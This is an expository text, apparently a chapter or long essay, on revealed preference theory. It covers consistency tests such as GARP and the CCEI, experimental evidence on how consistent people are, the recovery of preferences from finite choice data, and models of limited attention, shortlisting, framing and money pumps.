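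In the rice and lentil record, the ratios from week 1 to week 2 are 1/2 for rice and 2 for lentils. Their simple average is 1.25, but their weighted average is only 2/3 because she spent £8 of her £9 on rice in week 2. Random spending is often this lopsided with two goods, but with fifty it is usually spread across many of them, so the weighted average rarely falls far below the simple one and cycles rarely form.

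Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with price variation based on the purchases of 2,100 households in the Denver area. With 10 purchases, more than 90% of random behaviour passes once there are 9 goods, and more than 95% once there are 11. Even with 50 purchases, 95% of random behaviour passes when there are 20 goods.

One remedy is to test groups of goods separately. With 24 goods and 10 purchases, 99.96% of random behaviour passes the ordinary test. If the observer divides the goods into six groups of four and requires the purchases to pass within every group as well as overall, only about 7% passes. But this stricter test assumes that a shopper's ranking of vegetables, for example, does not depend on which meat she buys. If that assumption is wrong, someone whose choices do fit an ordering may fail.

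Some experimenters choose each new budget so that the participant can just afford her previous bundle, but this can make random behaviour harder to detect. In the simulations with 10 goods, 97% of random behaviour passed under this design, compared with 77% when each budget was independent of earlier choices.

### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran the best-known large study, *Who Is (More) Rational?*, with 1,182 adults recruited from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts along a randomly drawn budget line. Each account was equally likely to be the one that counted, and at the end the experimenters paid out one round at €0.25 a point.

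The average CCEI was 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 random choosers. All of them violated GARP at least once, and their average CCEI was 0.659. Among the real participants, 22.8% had no violations and 45.2% scored above 0.95. People with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, and younger people were more consistent than older ones.

Among people with similar incomes, education, occupations and households, a consistency score one standard deviation higher was also associated with 15–19% more household wealth. Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a decision-making ability that matters well beyond the experiment. The association hardly changed when they controlled for measures related to people's preferences, beliefs and constraints. This kind of experiment still cannot show that consistency made anyone richer, because something they did not measure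 could affect both.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the same people are consistent in different settings. They took two years of purchase records from a supermarket chain in southern China and invited frequent customers to an experiment. The 1,055 participants each made 22 choices much like those in the Dutch study. The researchers combined each person's supermarket purchases into monthly quantities and average prices of meat and vegetables.

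| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCEI | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Approximate utility maximisers under the permutation test | 77.1% | 22.7% |

The mean scores are almost equal, but most of the supermarket records are hard to distinguish from shuffled versions of themselves. A person's score in the experiment also did not correlate meaningfully with her score in the supermarket on any of the four indices Chen and colleagues used.

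In a second experiment, 302 other customers made choices about risk, sharing money with a stranger, and food. Their consistency scores on these tasks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41, so people who are consistent in one experimental task tend to be somewhat consistent in others. Supermarket scores from different years had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19. A score that predicts the same person's shopping in other years so weakly is unlikely to predict her choices in an experiment. The lack of a link between the two settings may therefore reflect noisy measurement as well as a real difference in how people choose. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of separate skills.

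Stricter tests leave fewer people fully consistent. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in a different event. One event had a known probability of 1/3, and participants did not know how the remaining 2/3 was divided between the other two. Twenty people satisfied GARP exactly. One still passed when the ordering also had to treat the two events with unknown probabilities alike and respect stochastic dominance given the known probabilities. Nobody passed when it had to respect dominance with all three events equally likely. CCEI scores were similar to those from an otherwise identical experiment in which participants knew all three probabilities, so not knowing two of them did not make people noticeably less consistent.

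### Simple rules and missing preferences

If the test has enough power, a high score is good evidence that someone did not choose at random, but weaker evidence that she compared the options and took the one she liked best. Someone who always spends half her money on each of two goods, perhaps to avoid thinking about prices, satisfies GARP perfectly because her purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may use such rules to cope with a complicated task, and that the ordering their choices reveal may then differ from their true one.

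Low scores are ambiguous too. Like the traveller who had no view on how Ayr compared with Cork, a shopper with incomplete preferences can choose in cycles even though her strict preferences contain none. If she always wants more of every good but has no view on how much rice is worth giving up for a kilogram of lentils, she may pick any point on the budget line, and her record then looks like that of someone choosing at random.

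The CCEI, the Houtman–Maks index and the money pump index don't distinguish her from someone whose strict preferences are circular. Dziewulski's model doesn't either, because it allows conflicts between weak revealed preferences to come from vague judgements, options the person cannot compare, or differences she fails to notice.

To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to give people an alternative to choosing. Dohmen and Gerasimou, for example, let participants postpone a decision at a small cost. If someone who chooses in cycles postpones those same decisions when she can, she probably has no ranking of the options. If she still chooses in cycles when she could postpone, circular preferences become more likely, although she may also have made mistakes or changed her mind between choices.

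## Which comparisons the choices settle

When a record passes one of these tests, at least one ordering fits it, and usually many do. In *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, Da Silva and Bonini (2026) distinguish three cases: choices that contain no direct reversals, choices that fit one transitive ordering, and choices that fit such an ordering but also fit others. They note that finite records often fall into the third case.

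An ordering is *admissible* if it meets the observer's standard, weak or strict, and respects anything else the observer assumes, such as a dominance order. A comparison is *settled* if all admissible orderings agree on it. If the colleague rules out ties and has seen only Monday's lunch, three of the six possible orders are admissible. All three put burrito above pasta, so that comparison is settled. One puts sushi first, one second and one last, so sushi's comparisons with burrito and pasta are not settled.

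### From chains to settled comparisons

Choices can settle how someone ranks two bundles she has never bought. In week 2 of the first rice and lentil example, when both foods cost £1 a kilogram, the shopper bought 3 kg of rice and 5 kg of lentils. A bundle of 3 kg of rice and 5.5 kg of lentils is better than that purchase because it has more lentils and the same amount of rice. Her purchase is at least as good as 7 kg of rice and 1 kg of lentils, which also cost £8 that week. Every admissible ordering therefore ranks the bundle with 5.5 kg of lentils above the one with 1 kg.

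Suppose a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP. Nishimura and colleagues prove that a chain of choices and dominance steps leads from x to y if and only if every continuous, increasing utility function that fits the purchases ranks x at least as high as y. Some such chain contains a strict step if and only if all of these functions rank x strictly higher.

If a chain leads from x to y, every admissible ordering ranks x at least as high as y, because each step in the chain holds under all of them. If no chain leads from x to y, some admissible ordering ranks y strictly above x. When a chain leads from y to x, y already ranks strictly higher. When no chain connects them in either direction, the observer can place y above x and use the extension theorem to fill in the remaining comparisons.

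An observer can therefore check whether the choices settle a comparison by adding the opposite comparison to the record and running the test again. If the record fails once the observer adds "y is strictly better than x", then every admissible ordering ranks x at least as high as y. If it fails even with "y is at least as good as x", they all rank x strictly higher. The same check works for an observer who assumes convex preferences, since Quah and Tang's test accepts weak and strict comparisons as separate inputs.

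Assuming convexity can settle comparisons even where no purchases could refute the assumption. Suppose rice and lentils both cost £1 per kg, and a shopper buys 4 kg of rice one week and 4 kg of lentils the next. She could have afforded either bundle both times, so she must like them equally. A bundle with 2 kg of each would also have cost £4, so she likes it no more than the other two. Under convexity she must like it just as much, but without convexity she may like it less.

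Varian, who posed the problem of recovering preferences in 1982, considered only concave utility functions, so his method settles more comparisons than the method of Nishimura and colleagues, who warn that the additional conclusions can be false. For example, someone who enjoys risk may prefer a large payout in one of two possible events to a moderate payout in both, and an observer who assumes her utility function is concave would get her preferences wrong.

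### What the two standards settle

Even with ties allowed, only one ordering strictly rationalises the lunch record from Monday to Wednesday, the one that ranks burrito first, pasta second and sushi third. Four orderings weakly rationalise it, namely that one and the three in which burrito ties with pasta, pasta ties with sushi, or all three tie. Under the weak standard, the record settles that burrito is at least as good as pasta and that pasta is at least as good as sushi, but it settles no strict preference. Without further assumptions, no record can settle a strict preference under this standard, because indifference among all the options weakly rationalises any record.

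If the colleague knows in advance that she likes burrito more than sushi, that rules out total indifference and leaves three orderings. She must prefer burrito to pasta, pasta to sushi, or both, but the choices don't settle which.

Under the weak standard, choices can still establish that options are tied, as in the three-choice cycle, where only total indifference fits. Nishimura and colleagues show that such ties arise only from chains. If a record passes their test, some admissible ordering ranks every unchosen option below the chosen one, unless a chain leads from the unchosen option back to something chosen from the same menu.

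### Counting the orderings that remain

Ten options have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings without ties. Suppose an observer divides the options into five separate pairs and sees one choice from each. Swapping the two options in a pair turns an ordering that fits the choice into one that does not, so each choice halves the number of orderings that remain. The five choices leave 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 orderings and settle 5 of the 45 comparisons between options.

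Five choices settle more comparisons when they form a chain. If someone chooses a over b, b over c and so on down to f, those choices settle all 15 comparisons among the six options and leave 10!/6! = 5,040 possible orderings. Nine choices could settle the whole ordering if they happened to cover every pair of neighbours in it, but the observer does not know in advance which options are neighbours. No choice between two options is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining orderings, so any method needs at least 22 choices in the worst case.

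A choice from a larger menu settles more comparisons but leaves the rejected options unranked against each other. Basu and Echenique (2020) point out in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* that choosing x from {x, y, z} does not show whether y is preferred to z. A single choice from all ten options settles nine comparisons, yet it leaves 9! = 362,880 orderings possible, more than choices from the five separate pairs do.

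Menus that are good for learning an ordering may be useless for testing whether one exists. Any choices from the five separate pairs fit some ordering, so they could not have revealed an inconsistency. By contrast, if there are no ties, Monday's and Tuesday's choices had already settled the order of all three dishes, so Wednesday's choice could contradict that order but not add to it.

### Two utilities for the same purchases

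Afriat's construction produces a utility function, but the observer could have obtained a different one from the same purchases. With λ = 1 for both of the shopper's weeks, the function for x kilograms of rice and y of lentils was

U(x, y) = min{x + 2y − 6, x + y − 5}.

With the same u's, the first λ can be any number from 3/7 upwards. Setting it to 1/2 gives

V(x, y) = min{(x + 2y − 6)/2, x + y − 5}.

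Both functions make each purchase a best option in its week, but they disagree about bundles she could not afford in either week:

| Bundle | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg rice, no lentils | min{4, 5} = 4 | min{2, 5} = 2 |
| 3 kg rice, 5.5 kg lentils | min{8, 3.5} = 3.5 | min{4, 3.5} = 3.5 |

U ranks the rice above the mixed bundle, and V ranks the mixed bundle above the rice. The ranking reverses when the first λ is 7/8. If an observer computes only one solution, the ranking they report depends on which solution the software returns. Offering her these two bundles directly would settle which she prefers, though it could not rule out a tie. Reward functions inferred from sequences of actions have a similar ambiguity.

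### Bounds on choices not yet seen

Varian also asked what a record implies about purchases at new prices. He added a hypothetical purchase at those prices to the record and counted it as possible only if the record still satisfied GARP.

Suppose the price of rice rises to £2 per kg in week 3, lentils stay at £1 per kg, and the shopper has £11 to spend. She could buy up to 5.5 kg of rice. Her week 2 bundle would now cost exactly £11, so whatever she buys is revealed preferred to it. If she buys more than 3 kg of rice and spends the rest on lentils, her new bundle would have cost less than the £8 she spent in week 2, when she chose the other bundle. To satisfy GARP, she must therefore buy at most 3 kg of rice.

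If she has only £8 in week 3, the same record doesn't restrict how she divides it. Her earlier bundles would now cost £9 and £11, so she could afford neither, and nothing she buys would be revealed preferred to them. Further purchases can narrow such a forecast only if the new budget would cover at least one of the bundles bought.

Varian's method ranks a bundle that a consumer has never bought by finding prices at which she could have bought it without violating GARP. The method can fail if her choices are consistent only in pairs. *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2019) gives an example in which three purchases form a cycle and she could have afforded a fourth bundle each time. Choosing the fourth bundle at any prices would make some pair of her choices inconsistent. Varian's bounds then cannot rule out that it is the worst bundle of all, although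 it is plainly better than an empty basket. Aguiar and colleagues obtain useful bounds by applying the method to two purchases at a time and combining the results.

### Learning from more and more choices

With finitely many options, an observer who sees enough choices can settle every comparison, at least if there are no ties. Quantities of rice can vary continuously, so some comparisons will always remain open. At best, the observer's estimates can get closer to the person's ordering as the record grows.

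As noted earlier, estimates can drift towards total indifference even if they fit every choice. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) gives a simpler example of failure. The options are sums of money from £0 to £1, and the subject prefers more, but the experimenter never offers exactly £0. After any finite number of choices, some small amount above £0 is still lower than everything she has offered. A utility function that falls from 1 at £0 to 0 at that amount, then rises back to 1 at £1, fits all the choices but wrongly makes £0 as good as £1. More choices move the low point closer to £0 but never remove this error.

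Chambers and colleagues prove that any sequence of estimates that fit the choices will converge on the subject's preferences, even under the weak standard, if the options form a suitably well-behaved space and three conditions hold:

- The preferences that the experimenter allows are *locally strict*. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options as close as we like to x and y for which the preference is strict. This excludes regions of indifference.
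- The allowed preferences form a *closed* set, so that a sequence of them cannot approach something outside it. The functions with a dip near £0 are locally strict, but their limit is not, because it ties £0 with every other amount.
- The options offered eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the experimenter eventually offers every pair of the options she uses.

Local strictness matters because any two different preferences that satisfy it must disagree about some pair in such an experiment, so a wrong candidate will eventually conflict with a choice. A dominance order helps because requiring that more money be better rules out the dip.

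The result extends to people who make mistakes. The experimenter draws pairs of options at random and picks the allowed preference that conflicts with the fewest of the subject's choices. If ties have zero probability and the random draws can reach every part of the space, her estimate converges in probability to the true preference. She does not need to know how often the subject errs, but the subject must be more likely to choose the better option than the worse one in every pair. The method therefore does not correct for a bias that makes someone usually choose the worse option.

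Basu and Echenique use the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* to work out how many choices the experimenter needs, which convergence alone does not establish. The VC dimension is the number of pairs in the largest questionnaire whose answers the theory can fit, whatever the person chooses. For orderings of ten options it is nine, because any ten different pairs must contain a cycle, and no ordering fits someone who chooses in a circle around it. For a continuous range of options it is infinite, because the observer can always add another pair that shares no options with the others.

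A theory is *learnable* in their sense if some number of choices guarantees accurate predictions, with high probability, for every person the theory allows and however the pairs are drawn. This holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and the number of choices grows in proportion to it. Basu and Echenique compare three theories of how people choose between bets whose payoffs depend on which of several events occurs:

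- Under expected utility, a person assigns a probability to each event and averages the payoffs. If the payoffs are already in units of utility, the VC dimension equals the number of events, so 11 choices are enough to make a test of ten events possible to fail.
- Choquet expected utility allows beliefs that do not add up like probabilities. The dimension is then at least 252 for ten events and more than 180,000 for twenty.
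- Under max–min expected utility, a person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each bet by its worst average. With three or more events, the dimension is infinite.

The convergence theorem is consistent with an infinite dimension, because estimates may still approach each person's preferences even though no fixed number of choices guarantees a given accuracy for everyone. Assumptions that narrow the theory reduce the number of choices required, but they may exclude a person's actual preferences.

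### Strength of preference

The woman ranks burrito above pasta and pasta above sushi, but because utility is ordinal, this ranking does not show how much more she likes one dish than another. Her choices from more menus of the same dishes cannot show it either.

Choices among lotteries can show how large one difference in utility is relative to another. Suppose she follows expected utility theory, and we assign a utility of 1 to a burrito and 0 to sushi. The colleague offers her either pasta for certain or a ticket that gives her a burrito with probability p and sushi otherwise, so the ticket's expected utility is p. If she takes the pasta when p is 70% but the ticket when p is 90%, the utility of pasta is between 0.7 and 0.9. The difference in utility between sushi and pasta is then between 2⅓ and 9 times the difference between pasta and a burrito. Assigning different numbers to the burrito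 and sushi would change the utilities but not the ratio between these differences. Offering her tickets with p between 70% and 90% would narrow the range.

The calculation depends on the *independence axiom*, which requires her ranking of two options to stay the same if she mixes each with the same third option in the same proportions. If she violates it, different tickets may imply different ratios. Even if she satisfies it, the ratio describes only how she trades chances of one dish for another. She may take the pasta because she likes it almost as much as a burrito, or because she dislikes leaving lunch to chance, and the same utility function fits both explanations.

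A theory can give each person a unique utility function, apart from the choice of scale, without ensuring that it can be estimated from finite data. Decision theorists often prove uniqueness and conclude that choices can reveal the function, but *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that utility functions can fit larger and larger records of choices without approaching the true function or any equivalent one. For many theories, including expected utility, the paper proves that this problem disappears when the options pay money, the person prefers an option that pays more in every event, and the experiment recovers her preferences. The experimenter can then recover both her beliefs and her utility for money.

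None of this makes utilities comparable between people. Suppose the woman and her colleague must share one dish, and he ranks sushi first and burrito last. If each person's scale runs from 0 to 1, burrito and sushi both have a total utility of 1. If we double his numbers, sushi wins by 2 to 1, and if we halve them, burrito wins by 1 to 0.5. Neither change affects any choice that either of them would make, including choices among lotteries. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1 is a decision about how much each person should count. If a third friend picks the dish, her choice may show how she weighs their interests, but someone else could weigh them differently without misreading either person's choices.

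## Choices that depend on the menu, the framing or attention

Someone with clear preferences can still make choices that no ordering explains. The observer may describe the options differently from how the chooser sees them, or the chooser may overlook some of them. Some also argue that a person can violate the usual consistency conditions without being irrational.

### Describing the options differently

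Amartya Sen's best-known example is a dinner guest choosing fruit from a bowl. She politely takes nothing if the bowl holds one apple, but takes an apple if it holds two. She therefore declines an apple that she would choose if there were a second one in the bowl. This violates alpha, so no ordering without ties fits her choices.

The guest wants to leave something for the others, so taking the last apple is different for her from taking an apple while another remains. If the observer treats these as separate options, one ordering explains both choices: taking an apple while another remains comes first, taking nothing comes second, and taking the last apple comes third.

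A chooser can also learn about the options from the menu itself. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, discuss a diner who picks chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Sen's explanation is that she takes the frog's legs as a sign of how good the other dishes are. Steak from a kitchen that cooks frog's legs is then a different option from steak from an unknown kitchen.

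Sometimes a chooser ignores differences between options that an observer takes into account. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and, without reading them, picks the first because she likes the top of the pile. An observer would wrongly infer that she prefers that candidate.

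### Limits on redescription

Any record of choices can be made to fit a preference ordering if there are no limits on how the observer redescribes the options. If the description of each option includes the whole menu, then "sushi when there was pasta" and "sushi when there was no pasta" are different options. No option appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. But the record then can't be used to predict choices from a new menu, because every option on that menu is also new.

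Kalai and colleagues study a similar freedom, in which the person may use different orderings on different menus. If she chooses one option from each menu drawn from n options, n − 1 orderings are always enough. To see why, let b be an option she does not choose from the full menu. For each other option a, write down an ordering with a first and b second. This ordering explains every choice of a. If she chooses b from a smaller menu, some option is missing, and the ordering that puts that option first makes b the best of the rest.

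"Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales" suggests judging an explanation by how few preference orderings it needs. As the number of options n grows, the share of choice functions that need fewer than n − 1 orderings falls to zero, so an explanation that needs only two is informative when there are many options. It is uninformative with three dishes, because two orderings can explain any record of choices among them.

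Counting orderings can mislead, though. Another of Sen's guests always takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. This one motive explains all her choices, but explaining her choices from n slices with orderings alone takes log₂ n of them, rounded up, which is 3 for 8 slices and 10 for 1,000. Kalai and colleagues agree that an observer who knew her motive should add it to the description of the slices instead.

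A better limit is to fix in advance which differences between options count. If the only difference that counts is whether an apple is the last in the bowl, the apple-taker's choices can again be inconsistent. They would be if she took one of two apples but declined one of three, because neither apple would be the last.

The observer cannot tell from her choices which differences to allow. She may leave the last apple out of politeness, or because she suspects that everyone else left it for a reason. Seeing whether she takes the last apple when alone would help only if the observer assumes that being alone changes what is polite and nothing else she cares about.

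Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, make this kind of assumption explicit. In their theory, a person compares two options by the motivating reasons that are true of each, such as "this leaves an apple for someone else", and a single *weighing relation* ranks the possible combinations of reasons. They deliberately leave open which propositions can serve as reasons. On one simple account they mention, a proposition can be a person's reason only if she draws the distinction it relies on, so someone who never distinguishes an even number of grains of sand from an odd one cannot choose on that basis. Whether she draws a distinction is a fact about her psychology, and an observer needs evidence beyond the menu and her choice to learn it.

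### Limited attention

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, keep the options as they are and suppose the chooser notices only some of them. She has a preference ordering without ties and takes the best of the options she notices on menu S, which form her *consideration set*, Γ(S). If the observer assumes nothing about Γ, any ordering fits any record of choices, because the chooser may have noticed only what she took.

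They therefore add one condition. If she does not notice x on a menu, removing x leaves her consideration set unchanged:

if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S without x).

They call a Γ that meets this condition an *attention filter*. Someone who reads only the first page of search results has an attention filter, because removing a product from page two does not change page one.

Suppose she takes x from a menu but takes something else when y is removed. If she had not noticed y, removing it would have changed neither her consideration set nor her choice. So she must have noticed y and still taken x, which means x is revealed preferred to y.

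The lunch record contains such a case. On Wednesday, when all three dishes were available, the woman took the burrito. On Thursday, when only the pasta was missing, she took the sushi. She must have noticed the pasta on Wednesday, so she prefers the burrito to it. The record does not show where the sushi ranks. She may like it best but overlook it whenever there is pasta, or she may like it least and have overlooked the burrito on Thursday.

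The exact test is a weaker version of WARP. Every set S of options must contain an option x* such that, for any menu T containing x*, if she chooses something in S from T and removing x* would change her choice, then she chose x*. WARP is the same except that it omits the clause about removing x*. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that when the observer sees one choice from every menu, the model fits if and only if the weaker condition holds, and that this condition is equivalent to having no cycles among the preferences revealed by removing options.

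All 24 possible choice functions on three options fit the model, while only 6 fit an ordering without ties. Only removing a dish from the full menu can reveal a preference, so every revealed preference is for the dish chosen from that menu over another dish, and no cycle can form. With a fourth dish, the model can fail. If the woman took pasta from {burrito, pasta, soup} but soup from {pasta, soup}, she would reveal that she prefers pasta to the burrito, which contradicts what she revealed on Wednesday and Thursday.

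Under this model, an observer can infer nothing about the preferences of someone whose choices satisfy WARP, because she may have compared every option or noticed only the ones she took. The colleague learned that the woman prefers the burrito to pasta only because her choice on Thursday was inconsistent with her earlier ones. He could learn more from eye-tracking. He could also assume that she always notices at least two options, in which case her choices from pairs would reveal her whole ordering. But her choices from pairs form a cycle, so if she has an ordering, the assumption is false.

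It may seem safer to avoid modelling attention and rely on choices that never conflict. Bernheim and Rangel proposed treating y as better than x if the person sometimes chooses y when x is available and never chooses x when y is available. Masatlioglu and colleagues show how this can go wrong. A customer likes four products in the order A, B, C, D, but visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products:

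- When all four are in stock, the aisle holds C and D, and she takes C.
- When D sells out, B replaces it, and she takes B.
- When C sells out too, the aisle holds A and B, and she takes A.

The shop puts D in the first aisle whenever it has any, and never puts B there with it. She therefore never takes B when D is in stock, and she takes D when those are the only two products, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks D above B. The attention model correctly ranks B above D. Her choice changed from B when C was removed, so she prefers B to C, and it changed from C when D was removed, so she prefers C to D.

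Inattention also matters when the researcher knows the right answer. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, set the value of each attribute of the options and found that participants reacted much more to some attributes than others. Telling them the value of a desirable attribute greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value and knew that the message was random. An economist who inferred their preferences from these responses could be badly wrong.

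### Shortlisting

People may also notice every option but compare them in stages. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) models a person who first eliminates every option that another option on the menu beats on one criterion, then uses a second criterion to choose from what remains. The criteria and their order stay the same on every menu. Neither criterion has to be transitive or rank every pair of options.

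This procedure can also produce the lunch record. Suppose the woman first rejects any dish that is clearly worse value than another on the counter, then takes the tastiest of the rest. The only clear difference in value is that sushi is worse value than pasta, and she finds sushi tastiest, then burrito, then pasta. With all three dishes available, she rejects the sushi and takes the burrito. Without the pasta, she has no reason to reject the sushi, so she takes it.

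Choice cycles like hers are common. Manzini and Mariotti cite a 1991 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 64% of participants made cyclical choices among three options at least once.

If the observer sees one choice from every menu, the choices fit shortlisting if and only if they meet two conditions:

- *Expansion* (gamma for single choices): if she chooses x from each of two menus, she also chooses it from the two combined.
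- *Weak WARP*: if she chooses x over y when they are the only options, and again from some larger menu, she never chooses y from a menu in between. Someone who prefers steak to fish, both on their own and alongside a long list of pizzas, does not switch to fish when the list is short.

Shortlisting fits 12 of the 24 choice functions on three options: the 6 that fit an ordering without ties and the 6 whose choices from pairs form a cycle. The other 12 violate Expansion, because one option is chosen over each of the others in pairs but is not chosen from all three. Adding more stages does not let shortlisting fit these 12. The first stage that ranks this option against a rival must rank it higher, since it is chosen from the pair, and that stage eliminates the rival before a later stage could reverse the ranking.

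One of these excluded patterns is a form of the *attraction effect*, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar, better one more popular. A shopper chooses x over y, but switches to y when the menu also includes a decoy that is worse than both. Limited attention can explain this if she notices y only when the decoy is there. Her switch then reveals that she prefers y to the decoy, but not whether she prefers y to x.

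Rubinstein and Salant describe much the same two-stage procedure and test it with a single condition. If adding y to a menu makes the person switch from x to a third option, she must never choose x from any menu that contains y. In the lunch record, adding pasta to burrito and sushi makes her switch from sushi to the burrito. Shortlisting can explain this only if pasta eliminated the sushi.

In *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, Dutta and Horan (2013) work out what else such a record reveals. Pasta must beat sushi in the first stage, or sushi would have survived on Wednesday and ruled out the burrito. Sushi must beat the burrito only in the second stage, because beating it in the first would have eliminated the burrito on Wednesday. The burrito may beat pasta in either stage.

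| | Limited attention | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Why she switched on Thursday | The pasta's absence changed what she noticed | The pasta was no longer there to eliminate the sushi |
| Burrito and pasta | She prefers the burrito | The burrito wins, in either stage |
| Pasta and sushi | Not settled | Pasta wins in the first stage |
| Sushi and burrito | Not settled | Sushi wins in the second stage |

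The four lunches fit both models, so the colleague needs some other reason to prefer one. Even if he knows she makes shortlists, he still has to decide which stage reflects what she wants. Dutta and Horan give examples of each. If someone has to choose between options that her preferences do not rank, her preferences operate in the first stage and the second only breaks ties. If she first narrows the products to those that catch her attention, her preferences operate in the second stage.

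### Frames

Observers often know more than the menu and the choice. For example, they may know the order in which a website showed its products. Rubinstein and Salant, who study choices from lists, argue that observers should use such information when they have it.

Suppose the woman reads down a menu board and orders the first dish that is good enough, or the last dish if none is. If the burrito and the pasta are both good enough, she orders whichever is listed first. A colleague can see that she follows a fixed rule only by recording the order in which the dishes are listed. Otherwise, the colleague just sees her reverse her choice between the same two dishes.

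Her rule satisfies *partition independence*, the counterpart of path independence for lists. If she splits the list into parts, chooses from each part and then chooses among the winners, she gets the same dish as when she chooses from the whole list. Rubinstein and Salant show that anyone who meets this condition behaves as if she has an ordering that allows ties, and for each group of tied options either always takes the first one listed or always takes the last. If she orders the burrito wherever it appears, she reveals that she prefers it to the other dishes, but if she orders whichever of the burrito and pasta comes first, they are tied in the model.

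However, the tie may not be real. Someone who reads only the first line of the menu also satisfies partition independence, and the model describes her as indifferent among all the dishes even if she would love the one at the bottom.

In other work, the same two economists use the word *frame* for any observable detail that affects a choice without affecting how good the options are, such as a default. Suppose an employee stays in a pension scheme when her employer enrols her automatically, but does not join when she has to sign up. An observer who knows the default can predict both choices, but cannot tell from them whether she wants the pension.

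### Does rationality require consistency?

The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues in *Rational choice* that some people who violate alpha, beta or transitivity are still rational. He starts from the idea that rational people choose means that suit their ends. On his definition, a person is irrational if some sequence of decisions could lead her, through her own choices, to an outcome she would have rejected in a single choice among all the outcomes the sequence offered.

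Write T for a tree of decisions, T* for the set of all its final outcomes, and C*(T) for the outcomes she might reach by following her own choice function C through the tree. She is rational if

C*(T) ⊆ C(T*) for every tree T.

Ahmed illustrates a violation with a party guest who, given a choice of no wine, one glass or two, would want exactly one. But whenever she chooses only between one glass and two, she takes two. If the host offers a first glass and then a second, she ends up with none or two, although nobody stopped her from having one. She can see that her choices keep her from getting what she wants, and she would welcome a host who promised to stop serving her after the first glass.

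Applied to single menus, the definition becomes a condition on how a menu divides into smaller ones, which may overlap. However someone divides it, at least one of the smaller menus must lead the person only to options she would accept from the whole. The lunch record leaves open whether the woman meets this condition, because it lists only the dish she took each day. Two diners who would accept different dishes could both have produced it:

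| On the counter | Strict diner accepts | Flexible diner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| burrito, pasta, sushi | burrito | burrito or pasta |
| burrito, pasta | burrito | burrito |
| pasta, sushi | pasta | pasta |
| burrito, sushi | sushi | sushi |

The strict diner is irrational. Suppose the cafeteria offers a burrito and sushi at one counter, and pasta and sushi at another. She will end up with sushi or pasta, although she would have accepted only the burrito if offered all three dishes together.

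The flexible diner violates alpha, because she accepts pasta when all three dishes are available but not when the only options are a burrito and pasta. Her preferences between pairs also form a cycle. Yet she is rational on Ahmed's definition, because no matter how the cafeteria divides the three dishes between counters, some counter has pasta. From any counter with pasta she takes pasta or a burrito, and she would have accepted either from the whole range. The colleague could find out which diner the woman is by asking her on Wednesday whether she would have been happy with the pasta.

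The moral example for beta is a building about to fall on two children. You can do nothing, save one child, or save both, and saving either one or both would leave your arms crushed. Many people think it permissible to do nothing, but wrong to save only one child when you could save both. If you could save only one, either doing nothing or saving the child would be permissible. Someone willing to choose any permissible option, but no impermissible one, violates beta, and Ahmed argues that this does not make her irrational.

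Ahmed's definition still requires gamma and, when outcomes depend on chance, a principle close to the independence axiom. He finds it odd that rationality should demand a principle so far from obvious while allowing intransitive preferences.

### Money pumps and looking ahead

The usual reply to defenders of cyclic preferences is the money pump. The stamp collector paid for a series of swaps that left her where she started, but she could have avoided the loss by looking ahead. In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump that works even on someone who looks ahead, and in 2020 he and Johan Gustafsson published a simpler one. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, including transitivity.

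Their simpler pump works on anyone who prefers burrito to pasta, pasta to sushi and sushi to burrito, provided that a penny makes no difference to these preferences. She faces up to three decisions:

1. She can buy a burrito for a penny, or wait.
2. If she waits, she can have free pasta, or wait again.
3. If she waits again, she can have a free burrito or free sushi.

A planner works backwards. At the third decision she would take the sushi, so at the second she would be choosing between pasta and sushi, and would take the pasta. At the first, she is therefore choosing between a burrito for a penny and free pasta. She pays the penny, although she could have had the burrito for nothing by waiting twice. At each decision, the option she plans to take ends the sequence, so she never has to assume that she would choose sensibly after making a mistake. A common objection to Rabinowicz's earlier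 pump is that it requires this assumption.

Ahmed's reply to the earlier pump applies here too. Suppose she would accept any of the free dishes, but not the burrito for a penny, if she saw all four outcomes together. She can then reason that paying leads to an outcome she would reject and waiting does not, so she waits and gets pasta or sushi for free. In Ahmed's view, the pump works only on people who combine cyclic preferences with backward reasoning, and nobody can show her, by her own standards, that she should reason backwards.

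This defence requires the flexible diner to be quite tolerant. Suppose she can go to one counter with free pasta and a burrito for a penny, or to another with a free burrito and free sushi. She will pay for the burrito at the first or take the sushi at the second. She would therefore fail if she still accepted only the free burrito or the free pasta when choosing from all four outcomes.

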